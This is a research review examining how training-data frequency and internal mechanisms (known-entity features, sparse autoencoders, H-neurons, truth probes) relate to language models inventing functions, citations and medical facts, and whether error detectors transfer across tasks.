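Accuracy also rises with frequency in medicine. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) asked models what the abbreviations in clinical notes stand for, and estimated how many documents in public training sets use each abbreviation with the same meaning. The rank correlation between this estimate and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models. Raw counts, which include pages where "CA" means California rather than cancer, gave weaker correlations of 0.44 to 0.66.

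The relevant frequency is how often a term appears in the training text, which may differ greatly from how often it appears in a hospital. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, a public training set. Of the models Jia and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the abbreviation right.

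Bombieri et al. (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, also found that models were more accurate on entries in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, when those entries appeared more often on the web. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) reports 93% accuracy on clinical drugs but only 55% on hormones and 41% on signs and symptoms, and attributes the low scores mainly to rare terms. This is weaker evidence, because questions about symptoms may be harder than questions about drugs for reasons other than rarity.

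In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) made a fairer comparison, between two kinds of fact about the same drug. Indications are the conditions a drug treats, and contraindications are the conditions that make it unsafe to take. Across 574 drugs, Wikipedia articles and research abstracts together named 29.0% of the indications but only 15.9% of the contraindications.

The team then gave five-option questions to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% to 49.8%. Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, where guessing would score 20%. A drug's fame can't explain this gap, since both kinds of fact concern the same drugs. Rayeed and colleagues call the link with text a correlation because they don't know exactly what was in Qwen's training text. Today's leading models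 are far larger and may well answer many more contraindication questions correctly.

One of their results fits the theory less well. Even among facts that Wikipedia mentions, the 14-billion-parameter model was right about 84.2% of indications but only 40.0% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses near the beginning and put its warnings in long lists. Another possibility is that the uses appear many more times elsewhere on the web. They recorded only whether a text mentions a fact, not how often, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

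### Function names follow patterns

The singleton theorem assumes that one answer gives no clue to another, which isn't true of function names. Programmers name functions by convention, partly so that other people can guess the names. For example, the rare functions in CloudAPIBench include `send_dtmf_tones`, and the comment in its task is "Send DTMF tones to the current call". A model could get this name right from the comment without having seen the function. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 38.6% on rare functions, whereas a guess at an unknown birthday is right 0.3% of the time.

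The same convention also leads models to invent functions. In another task, the comment describes getting the latest upgrade details of a compose deployment. CodeGemma-7B, a small model from Google, called the nonexistent `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented pandas function `read_jsonl` also follows a naming pattern.

The theorem guarantees only a weak minimum error rate when few answers are plausible. It subtracts a term that is 2/364 for birthdays but 2/3 for a function with just three plausible wrong names. With a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum then drops below zero. The more general result about judging validity is still useful in this case. If a model gives the real name and the three wrong ones equal probability, that result gives a minimum error rate of 67%, and the actual rate is 75%.

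*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) is about scientific discovery, but its extension of Kalai and Vempala's theory also suits function names. The original theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. The extension adds a group of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible without settling whether they are true. If each has a probability *p* of being true, a model that produces them will make *p*/(1 − *p*) correct guesses for every fabrication. So if one in four plausible function names exists, a model that guesses among them will invent three functions for each one it gets right.

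They tested a related prediction by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Training sets with a larger share of facts that appear only once led to more correct proposals that the models had not seen before. The analogy to functions in code seems reasonable, but it would take a similar experiment to test it. A model that never extended a naming pattern would invent fewer functions, but it would also fail to guess `send_dtmf_tones`.

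References also follow patterns, but these help the model much less. A plausible volume and DOI made the invented *Annual Review* paper look real, but no rule leads from a title to its authors, so the model has little to go on except which names are common in the field. For a function, it can apply a rule that often works. Invented functions and invented papers may therefore both begin with something missing from the training text, but differ in how the model fills the gap.

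### Errors about common subjects

Some medical falsehoods are common in the training text. Jia and colleagues examined 12 disputed claims, including that magnet therapy is effective for arthritis. Of the documents that supported or rejected this claim, 54% to 95% supported it, depending on the training set. For the claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, the range was 56% to 75%. None of the three models they compared with these training sets denied either claim. The share of supporting documents also predicted the models' answers better than the number did.

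Rarity can't explain falsehoods that a model copies from its training text. The theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes that the training text is correct, and Kalai and colleagues list them as a separate source of error. These errors still come from the training statistics, but the remedy would be to correct the text rather than add more about rare subjects.

Models also confuse well-known items with one another. One of Niimi's faulty references concerns "Generative adversarial networks", a paper by Ian Goodfellow and others that has 19,612 citations. GPT-4.1 gave most of the authors correctly but called the paper "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow was also the lead author on an earlier paper with nearly the same title, and other researchers have written reviews of the subject. Niimi suggests that the model merged several of these records. Something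 similar can happen in code. For the common Amazon function `complete_lifecycle_action`, CodeGemma-7B supplied a setting called `LifecycleHookToken` instead of the real one, `LifecycleActionToken`.

The wrong meropenem dose is harder to classify. The drug is well known, but its dose for a small child on dialysis is a very specific fact. Frequency should arguably be measured for the exact fact and not for the drug, and the results on contraindications support this. But almost any error concerns something rare if you describe it precisely enough, so the theory could explain every mistake after the event. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by counting each function's appearances separately from the models' answers. To do the same for doses, researchers would first have to decide which combinations of age, weight and treatment are the same fact.

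Rarity also doesn't determine whether a model that lacks a fact will make one up. Rayeed and colleagues repeated their test with harder answer options and added the option "Not enough information to tell". On questions about contraindications, Granite-3.1-8B chose this option 67.5% of the time and answered wrongly about 20% of the time. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, chose it only 3% of the time and answered wrongly 64.0% of the time. Both models lacked most of these facts, but OLMo fabricated answers about three times as often.

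## Is there one internal check for whether the model knows something?

Differences like the one between Granite and OLMo could come from an internal check that detects a familiar name and then lets the model answer. This is the best candidate mechanism, though H-neurons, a small set of neurons whose activity predicts false answers, are another. If the same check covers functions, papers and drugs, a fault in it could cause all three kinds of fabrication.

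There is good evidence that models have such a check for the names of people, films, cities and songs. Nobody seems to have tested it on drugs or software packages, and there are reasons to doubt that it could detect an invented function.

### How Claude declines to answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the year before. They described the model's activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the text involves a particular thing, such as basketball or a question with no known answer. For a single prompt, they mapped which features raise or lower the activity of others. They then changed some features by hand to see whether the answer changed.

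One prompt was about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Haiku had no information about that name. When Haiku was continuing a text, as a base model does, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball, which is a reasonable guess because a sentence like this nearly always ends with the name of a sport. When Haiku was acting as an assistant and a user asked the question, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

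The map for the second answer has two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, and a group of "can't answer" features push it to apologise. Much of the activity in the "can't answer" features comes from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model to apologise, and these too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

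When the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The path towards naming a sport then determines the output, and Haiku answers "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by turning up the "known" features in the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". Other results fitted the account less well: turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

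### A familiar name and a missing fact

The check can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined to name a paper.

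None of the "known answer" features were active for the question about Batson, and turning them on made Haiku fabricate an answer. For the question about Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer this question too.

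This example is the most direct evidence so far on why a model answers when it should decline, because it traces a false citation inside the model. But it covers only one prompt, and the model made a false statement about a real paper, like giving the wrong dose of a real drug. The example therefore doesn't show how a model comes to invent a title.

The misfire could also explain the other opening examples. Pandas and meropenem are familiar names, and recognising them might trigger an answer even if the model lacks the particular function or dose. This is only a guess, since nobody has traced either error.

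Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how common such errors are in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They had two small models complete 12,293 factual statements, such as the city where a person was born. After each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than for the average correct answer, they attributed the error to an association with the name. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that many texts mention alongside him.

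For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) depended on the subject's name. Among the most popular subjects, the share was about 29%. Inside the model, these errors looked much like correct recall. Existing detectors scored an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on them, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that did not depend on the name. After training to decline, the model's refusal rate was 33% for name-dependent errors and 82% for the others.

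Some of the similarity follows from the method, because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their dependence on the name. But they also found the similarity in parts of the computation they had not used to select the errors. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. If so, a check for familiar names could work perfectly and still miss these errors. Some of them may be errors despite knowledge, where the model has stored the right fact but does not use it.

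### Features for known and unknown names

The work on Claude built on a finding from November 2024, when Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*).

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as Python code and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the activity of one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Adding up the active features gives back roughly the original hidden state:

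$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **x** is the hidden state, *a<sub>j</sub>* is the activity of feature *j*, **d**<sub>j</sub> is its direction and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing **x** poorly and for using many features at once. As a result, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing, though some don't.

Researchers can also turn a feature up by adding a multiple of **d**<sub>j</sub> to the hidden state, which, by the formula, has the same effect as increasing *a<sub>j</sub>*. This is called steering.

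Ferrando and colleagues tested names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, with between 7,487 and 10,895 names of each type. They asked the model for facts about each name. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. To find general features, they picked the one with the highest minimum score across the four types.

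The resulting "known" feature was active on LeBron James and the film "12 Angry Men". The "unknown" feature was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The most general features were in the middle layers.

Steering these features changed how often the chat version of the model refused to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals became much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

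The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Turning it up made the parts of the model that normally fetch facts about a name attend less to that name.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, where refusals serve little purpose, yet these features controlled refusals in the chat model. It seems that the model learns to recognize names in pretraining and that post-training then connects this recognition to refusals.

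### Recognition without refusal

That connection is often missing. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models from four families on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and on 240 invented names. A probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In the largest model of each family, it distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Part of this may come from the names' spelling, since a classifier given only their letters reached 0.79.

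Three of those four models never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though the signal was present. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities.

Brzezinka confirmed by steering that the signal can control refusals in Gemma. Pushing the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and Gemma then wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. The experiment used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka calculated the steering direction from the same athletes, so the effect on new names may be smaller.

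These results distinguish recognising a name from acting on that recognition. If post-training can teach a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people but not unfamiliar cities, it might also teach one to decline questions about unfamiliar drugs but not unfamiliar Python packages. The model would then use one recognition mechanism for all of these, but strengthening it would reduce fabrication only where the model had learned to decline.

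Brzezinka's results also link the internal signal to training statistics. In the models with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score rose with the number of views of a name's Polish Wikipedia page, but in Gemma and Qwen it hardly did. In two models tested before and after their Polish training, the rank correlation between score and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36. Training on more text about a subject apparently makes the signal reflect more finely which names appeared in the training data.

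Whether a model declines also depends on what the user asks about the name. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, put 15 kinds of question to four small models, with 200 invented names for each. The models' answers included "United States" for the country of the non-existent Tedoso Hall and "Scorpius" for the constellation of an invented star.

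The models fabricated most on questions where a single linear formula for all names roughly converts the model's representation of a name into its representation of the answer. Such a formula fits questions about a landmark's country better than questions about a company's chief executive. Across the 15 kinds of question, the correlation between how well the formula fits and the fabrication rate was 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the formula supplies a plausible answer even when the model has nothing stored about the name. They did not test this by intervening in the models, and a simpler possibility is that some questions have fewer plausible answers. Their checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation but don't rule it out.

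If they are right, the model could use the same check for familiar names everywhere, and the check could still fail more often for some facts than others. Nobody has measured whether a function's settings and a drug's dose are, in this respect, more like a landmark's country or a company's chief executive.

### Wrong programs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) applied Ferrando's method to code. They gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems, each with three tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. They then looked for features that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

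This study is about wrong programs, not invented names. In one problem, the model had to count how often each character appears in a piece of text. Its program used `dict.fromkeys`, a real Python function, but gave every character a count of zero. Some other failures may have involved invented functions, but the tests do not separate these from other errors. Tahimic and Cheng also searched for new features instead of trying the ones for known and unknown names, so their results can't show whether those features apply to code.

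The paper describes its best error-detecting feature as reliable, with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines the share of wrong programs that were flagged (98.5%) with the share of flagged programs that were wrong (70.3%). But the model failed about 70% of the problems, so flagging every program would also have given an F1 score of about 0.82. The feature's AUROC, which does not reward flagging everything, was only about 0.6.

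Steering did not do much better. Turning up the feature most associated with correct code fixed 4% of the wrong programs and broke 15% of the right ones. Removing that feature from the model's weights broke 84% of the right programs, compared with 19% for an unrelated feature, and often left only comments or an empty answer. This shows that the model needs the feature to write code, but not that the feature represents whether the code is correct.

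### Invented web page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an error that does involve invented names. The paper used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent that carried out tasks on live websites step by step. At each step, the prompt listed every action available on the page, and an action counted as fabricated if it was not on the list. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were fabricated. For example, when the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

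A probe predicted these fabrications with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the fabricated actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This resembles the internal check that Ferrando found, but both the probe and the steering worked much less well when Aghzal and colleagues changed only the format of the list. The direction evidently depended on the layout of the prompt as well as on whether the element existed.

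They also failed to trace the errors to particular parts of the model. Their best adjustment to selected parts fixed only 8.9% of the fabrications, and they found no features clearly connected to the problem in a ready-made sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, so it may have lacked features for this kind of task.

Like `read_jsonl`, the invented elements often followed a common pattern. Many websites have a "Search" or "Explore" element, just as many pandas functions begin with `read_`. But the agent did not need to know anything about CarMax, because the right options were in the prompt. Its mistake was closer to contradicting a document than to lacking a fact, and need not have involved a check on stored knowledge.

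### Names that the model supplies itself

The work on Claude and Gemma 2 looked at names that appeared in the question. In two of the three opening examples, though, the model supplied the false name itself. A check on the question could recognise pandas but would miss `read_jsonl`, which appears only in the answer. To catch that kind of error, the model would need to check names as it writes them.

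A single decision to answer or decline can't explain why a model lists real Python packages alongside names that aren't Python packages. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a weather-forecasting centre. The model recommended `cffi` and `iris`, which exist, but also `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which are not Python packages.

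Liu, Zhao and colleagues looked for the weights that most affect whether a model favours invented packages over real ones at the start of its answer, then trained small additions to those weights. In three models, this cut the share of invented packages by 65.4% on new requests for recommendations, but by only 12.8% when the models wrote code. The researchers did not look for features that detect known packages, but if one check controlled every package name, the two reductions should probably have been closer.

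Models may not have a single check for false citations either. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect false authors, titles, years, journals or conferences, and DOIs. Each probe worked well on its own part of the reference (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but was close to guessing on the other parts (0.46 to 0.59). However, the probes read each part after the model had written it, so an earlier, shared check on whether to offer a reference at all could still exist.

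### Drugs and other medical names

The evidence for medicine is thinner still. The Anthropic researchers traced how Claude reasons from symptoms to a diagnostic question, such as asking about neck stiffness after a sudden severe headache, but that work did not examine whether the model knew a particular drug. Ferrando and colleagues showed their features' activity on sample sentences, including one about the healing properties of an invented plant, Glibberthorn, but did not measure performance on medical names. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations, and tested them on answers to medical and other questions. Their results show that hidden states contain information about such errors, but not that this information comes from the check for familiar names.

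The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take the features that Ferrando and colleagues found with players, films, cities and songs, and measure the same features, unchanged, on common, obscure and invented drugs and packages. If the features separated the names a model knows from those it doesn't, researchers could then steer them to see whether the model starts or stops fabricating. Wrong doses and invented functions would need a further test, with questions that name a familiar drug or package but ask for a detail the model doesn't know.

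## Does a detector trained on one kind of fabrication catch the others?

Researchers have tested H-neurons, the other candidate for a shared mechanism, on a wider range of material than they have the check for familiar names. They have also tested how well ordinary probes transfer.

The tests so far mostly take detectors trained on trivia and apply them to biomedical questions, or move them from general statements to citations, or from one part of a reference to another. Detectors carry over fairly well between short factual questions on different subjects, but badly when the form of the task changes. This does not by itself show that different tasks have different causes of error, because detectors can also fail to carry over between the title and author list of the same reference, or between answers that a model reads and answers that it writes to the same questions.

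### Finding the neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons whose activity differs between true and false answers. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each, with some randomness in the answers. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer.

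In a sentence such as "The answer is Paris", only the last word can be false, so Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the words that state the fact. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model processed those words:

$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{j,t} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{t} \rVert}$$

Here **h**<sub>t</sub> is the total that a layer's neurons add to the hidden state at token *t*, **h**<sub>j,t</sub> is the part that comes from neuron *j*, and the bars stand for length. A neuron that is very active but hardly changes the hidden state gets a low score.

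A simple classifier then learned to recognise the marked words of false answers from these scores. It also trained on the marked words of true answers and the unmarked words of both, so that it would not pick neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar. A penalty during training pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The H-neurons are the neurons that kept a positive weight. They make up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

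### From trivia to medicine

Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers, without retraining, to biomedical questions from BioASQ and to NonExist, a set of questions about things that do not exist. One NonExist question is about who manufactures "volor pri octacap", an invented medicine. The table shows how often the classifiers were right, with the accuracy from using the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

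| Model | TriviaQA (%) | BioASQ (%) | NonExist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

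The H-neurons' accuracy was 3 to 12 points lower on the biomedical questions in BioASQ than on trivia. Half of the BioASQ answers were false, so guessing would score 50%, and the H-neurons beat both guessing and the random neurons in all six models. This is good evidence that the two subjects share some signal of a false answer.

The NonExist results are less consistent. In Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons did worse than random neurons and worse than guessing, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, so the task seems easy for reasons that have little to do with H-neurons. The only truthful reply to a question about a nonexistent medicine is to say that it doesn't exist, so the classifier may partly have separated confident answers from refusals.

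NonExist also tests only one kind of fabrication, in which the user supplies a false name and the model adds a manufacturer. When a model invents a paper or a function, it makes up the name itself.

### Over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suggest that H-neurons reflect "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3 and measured four kinds of behaviour:

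- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- adopting false information in the prompt
- dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it
- following harmful instructions.

All four generally became more common as the activity increased, although not steadily. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, gave in to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often as the activity increased further.

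If this account is right, an internal computation would be closely connected to the pressure to answer, and this would matter as much for code as for medicine. But post-training doesn't seem to create the signal. The classifiers still worked on the base versions of all six models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral models. In most models, post-training had also changed the H-neurons less than other neurons.

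The experiment measured compliance, though, not how many facts the models made up. When other researchers later changed the neurons' activity and counted wrong answers, they found much smaller effects.

### Six different tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained a separate classifier on each of six tasks and tested each one on all six. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the other five.

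| Task | AUROC, trained on the same task | AUROC, trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Identifying what a court decided | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial text | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| School science questions | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Moral judgements | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Spotting security flaws in code | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination "is not a single mechanism with a universal neural signature", but their results are weaker evidence about invented code, invented citations and wrong medical facts than this suggests. None of their tasks is medical, and only the trivia task clearly resembles fabrication. In the code task, the model judges whether existing code is vulnerable, so it has no opportunity to invent a function. Even the classifier trained on that task scored only 0.585, so it had learned almost nothing that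 could transfer to other tasks. In the financial task, a model that labels a positive sentence as neutral has misjudged text it was given.

The successful transfers also suggest that question format matters. Transfer worked best between law and school science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi propose that this is because both subjects need structured reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that both tests are multiple choice.

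Some scores were far below 0.5. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on security flaws scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it mostly ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign of opposed mechanisms. However, both tasks have two possible answers. If a model says "yes" too often in one task, a classifier can do well there by treating every "yes" as suspicious, and it will then do badly in a task where the model says "no" too often. The low score could therefore come from the model's bias towards one answer in each task, rather than from opposed mechanisms for errors.

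The tests were small, with between 26 and 264 items, which adds to the uncertainty. If 26 items were split evenly between right and wrong answers, a useless classifier could score from about 0.27 to 0.73 by chance. The average of 0.563 is more reliable because it covers 150 combinations of model and tasks. It is low but clearly above 0.5.

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activity up and down in three of the models. Fully silencing the neurons changed the error rate on the same task by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that H-neurons mark errors but cannot be used to control them. Their results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because the two teams measured different things, since a model can become more compliant without getting more trivia wrong.

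### A second look at trivia and biomedicine

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. In Gemma, they trained classifiers on trivia, on BioASQ, and on NQ-Open, a set of questions from the web.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
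| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The classifier trained on trivia scored higher on biomedical questions (BioASQ) than on trivia. The one trained on biomedical questions scored 0.969 on those but only 0.626 on trivia. If the model simply used the same mechanism for both subjects, transfer should be about equally good in both directions. The biomedical classifier may have learned something that works only on BioASQ.

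The labels are one possible explanation. Cavus and colleagues counted an explicit refusal as a wrong answer, whereas Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from their training data. If Gemma declines biomedical questions more often than trivia, a classifier can do well on BioASQ partly by recognising refusals. Cavus and colleagues also marked answers by looking for the expected words, so a correct answer in different words counted as wrong.

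The selected neurons overlapped only partly. The ten for Trivia and the eight for BioASQ had four in common, far more than chance would produce given Gemma's 348,160 neurons. Trivia and NQ-Open had one in common, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ. A classifier trained on one subject can therefore work on another even if the searches on the two subjects pick completely different neurons.

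This happens because many neurons carry similar information. Of the 22 neurons the team picked in three searches, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search left out. When several neurons rise and fall together, the penalty on the classifier's weights keeps one or two and drops the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which ones it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled data from the same subject, the overlap between two selections (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. Vaddi and Vaddi got 0.467 by changing only the random seed. Different H-neurons for code and medicine would therefore be poor evidence of different mechanisms, unless the two lists differed much more than lists from two searches within medicine do.

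Silencing H-neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If H-neurons caused false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. But refusals counted as wrong, so the experiment can't show whether Gemma gave more false answers or refused more often, which might be an improvement.

### Within a single reference

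Citations provide a stricter test, because a title and a list of authors can be wrong in the same reference. Chen and colleagues trained probes on each part of a reference in Qwen2.5-32B, and the probes performed close to chance on the other parts. Probes trained the same way on Mistral-Small-24B transferred noticeably better between parts. The near-chance result may therefore be specific to Qwen2.5-32B and not true of citations in general.

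Transfer may also depend on the tokens each probe was trained on. Each was trained only on its own part of the citation, so the probe for years was trained on digits and the probe for authors on names. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.830. At such an early layer, the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself and those near it. The probe could have reached that score by learning that the model gives some years too often, which would not help with names.

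Chen and colleagues then searched for neurons that predict errors in each part of a citation, using a method similar to that of Gao and colleagues. They found 224 neurons for titles and between 30 and 129 for each of the other parts. Silencing the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, correct years from 48.5% to 54.5%, and correct author lists from 17.5% to 20.2%. Journals and DOIs improved by one percentage point or less. Silencing random neurons lowered accuracy on all five parts.

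The results for years are odder. Titles, authors, journals and DOIs all became more accurate when Chen and colleagues silenced the neurons that predict wrong years, but the years themselves became slightly less accurate. If each part of a citation had its own mechanism, silencing those neurons should have made the years more accurate and not the other parts.

The probes therefore suggest that the parts of a reference are separate, while silencing the neurons suggests that they overlap. Neither result is very strong. The silencing tests used about 100 references per condition, so a change of one percentage point is about one reference, and the advantage over silencing random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). These tests are still more direct evidence about causes than the probes are.

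An entirely invented paper is an even stronger reason not to infer separate causes from a detector's failure to transfer. Its title, authors and DOI are all false because the model made up the whole reference at once. If a probe for false titles failed on false authors, that would be a poor reason to think the two errors had unrelated causes. A probe's failure to transfer between invented functions and wrong doses is no better evidence that those errors have unrelated causes.

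### From general statements to citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study mainly about how prompts and training affect false citations, Naboulsi (2026) also tested whether a general probe for truth would recognise them. Naboulsi trained the probe on a compressed version of Tülu-3-8B, using 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. The probe scored 0.947 on held-out statements of the same kind.

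The same probe scored 0.434 on 4,587 citations that Tülu had written itself, 2,363 of them fabricated. No other layer scored above 0.528. To see what chance would produce, Naboulsi retrained the probe 20 times with shuffled labels. Those probes scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 was no better than chance. A single transfer score of 0.6 in other studies may therefore mean very little.

Naboulsi trained another probe on some of the citations and tested it on citations from other questions, where it scored 0.886. So Tülu's hidden states differ between fabricated and real citations, but the general probe couldn't detect the difference. A measure of how readily the base model offers any citation for a question scored only 0.504, so the new probe was not just recognising hard questions.

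The citations came from questions about US case law, science and medicine, and a single probe covered all three. But Naboulsi divided them between training and testing by question, not by subject, so the score doesn't show whether a probe trained only on court cases would catch invented medical papers.

Before collecting the data, Naboulsi registered a plan to interpret a failure of the general probe as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as evidence that the model has no signal of fabrication. This reading is sensible because the two tests differ in much more than subject. The statements were complete sentences that someone else had written, whereas a citation is a string of names and numbers that Tülu produced. A planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model did not take place for lack of computing power.

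Detectors also transfer poorly in other settings. Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the exact words that contain the answer. Naboulsi reports that these probes scored 0.83 to 0.95 on trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias, but they did not transfer to new datasets without retraining. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, added a few trainable inputs to the prompt. This improved detection within each of their datasets, which covered trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions, but transfer between very different datasets remained difficult.

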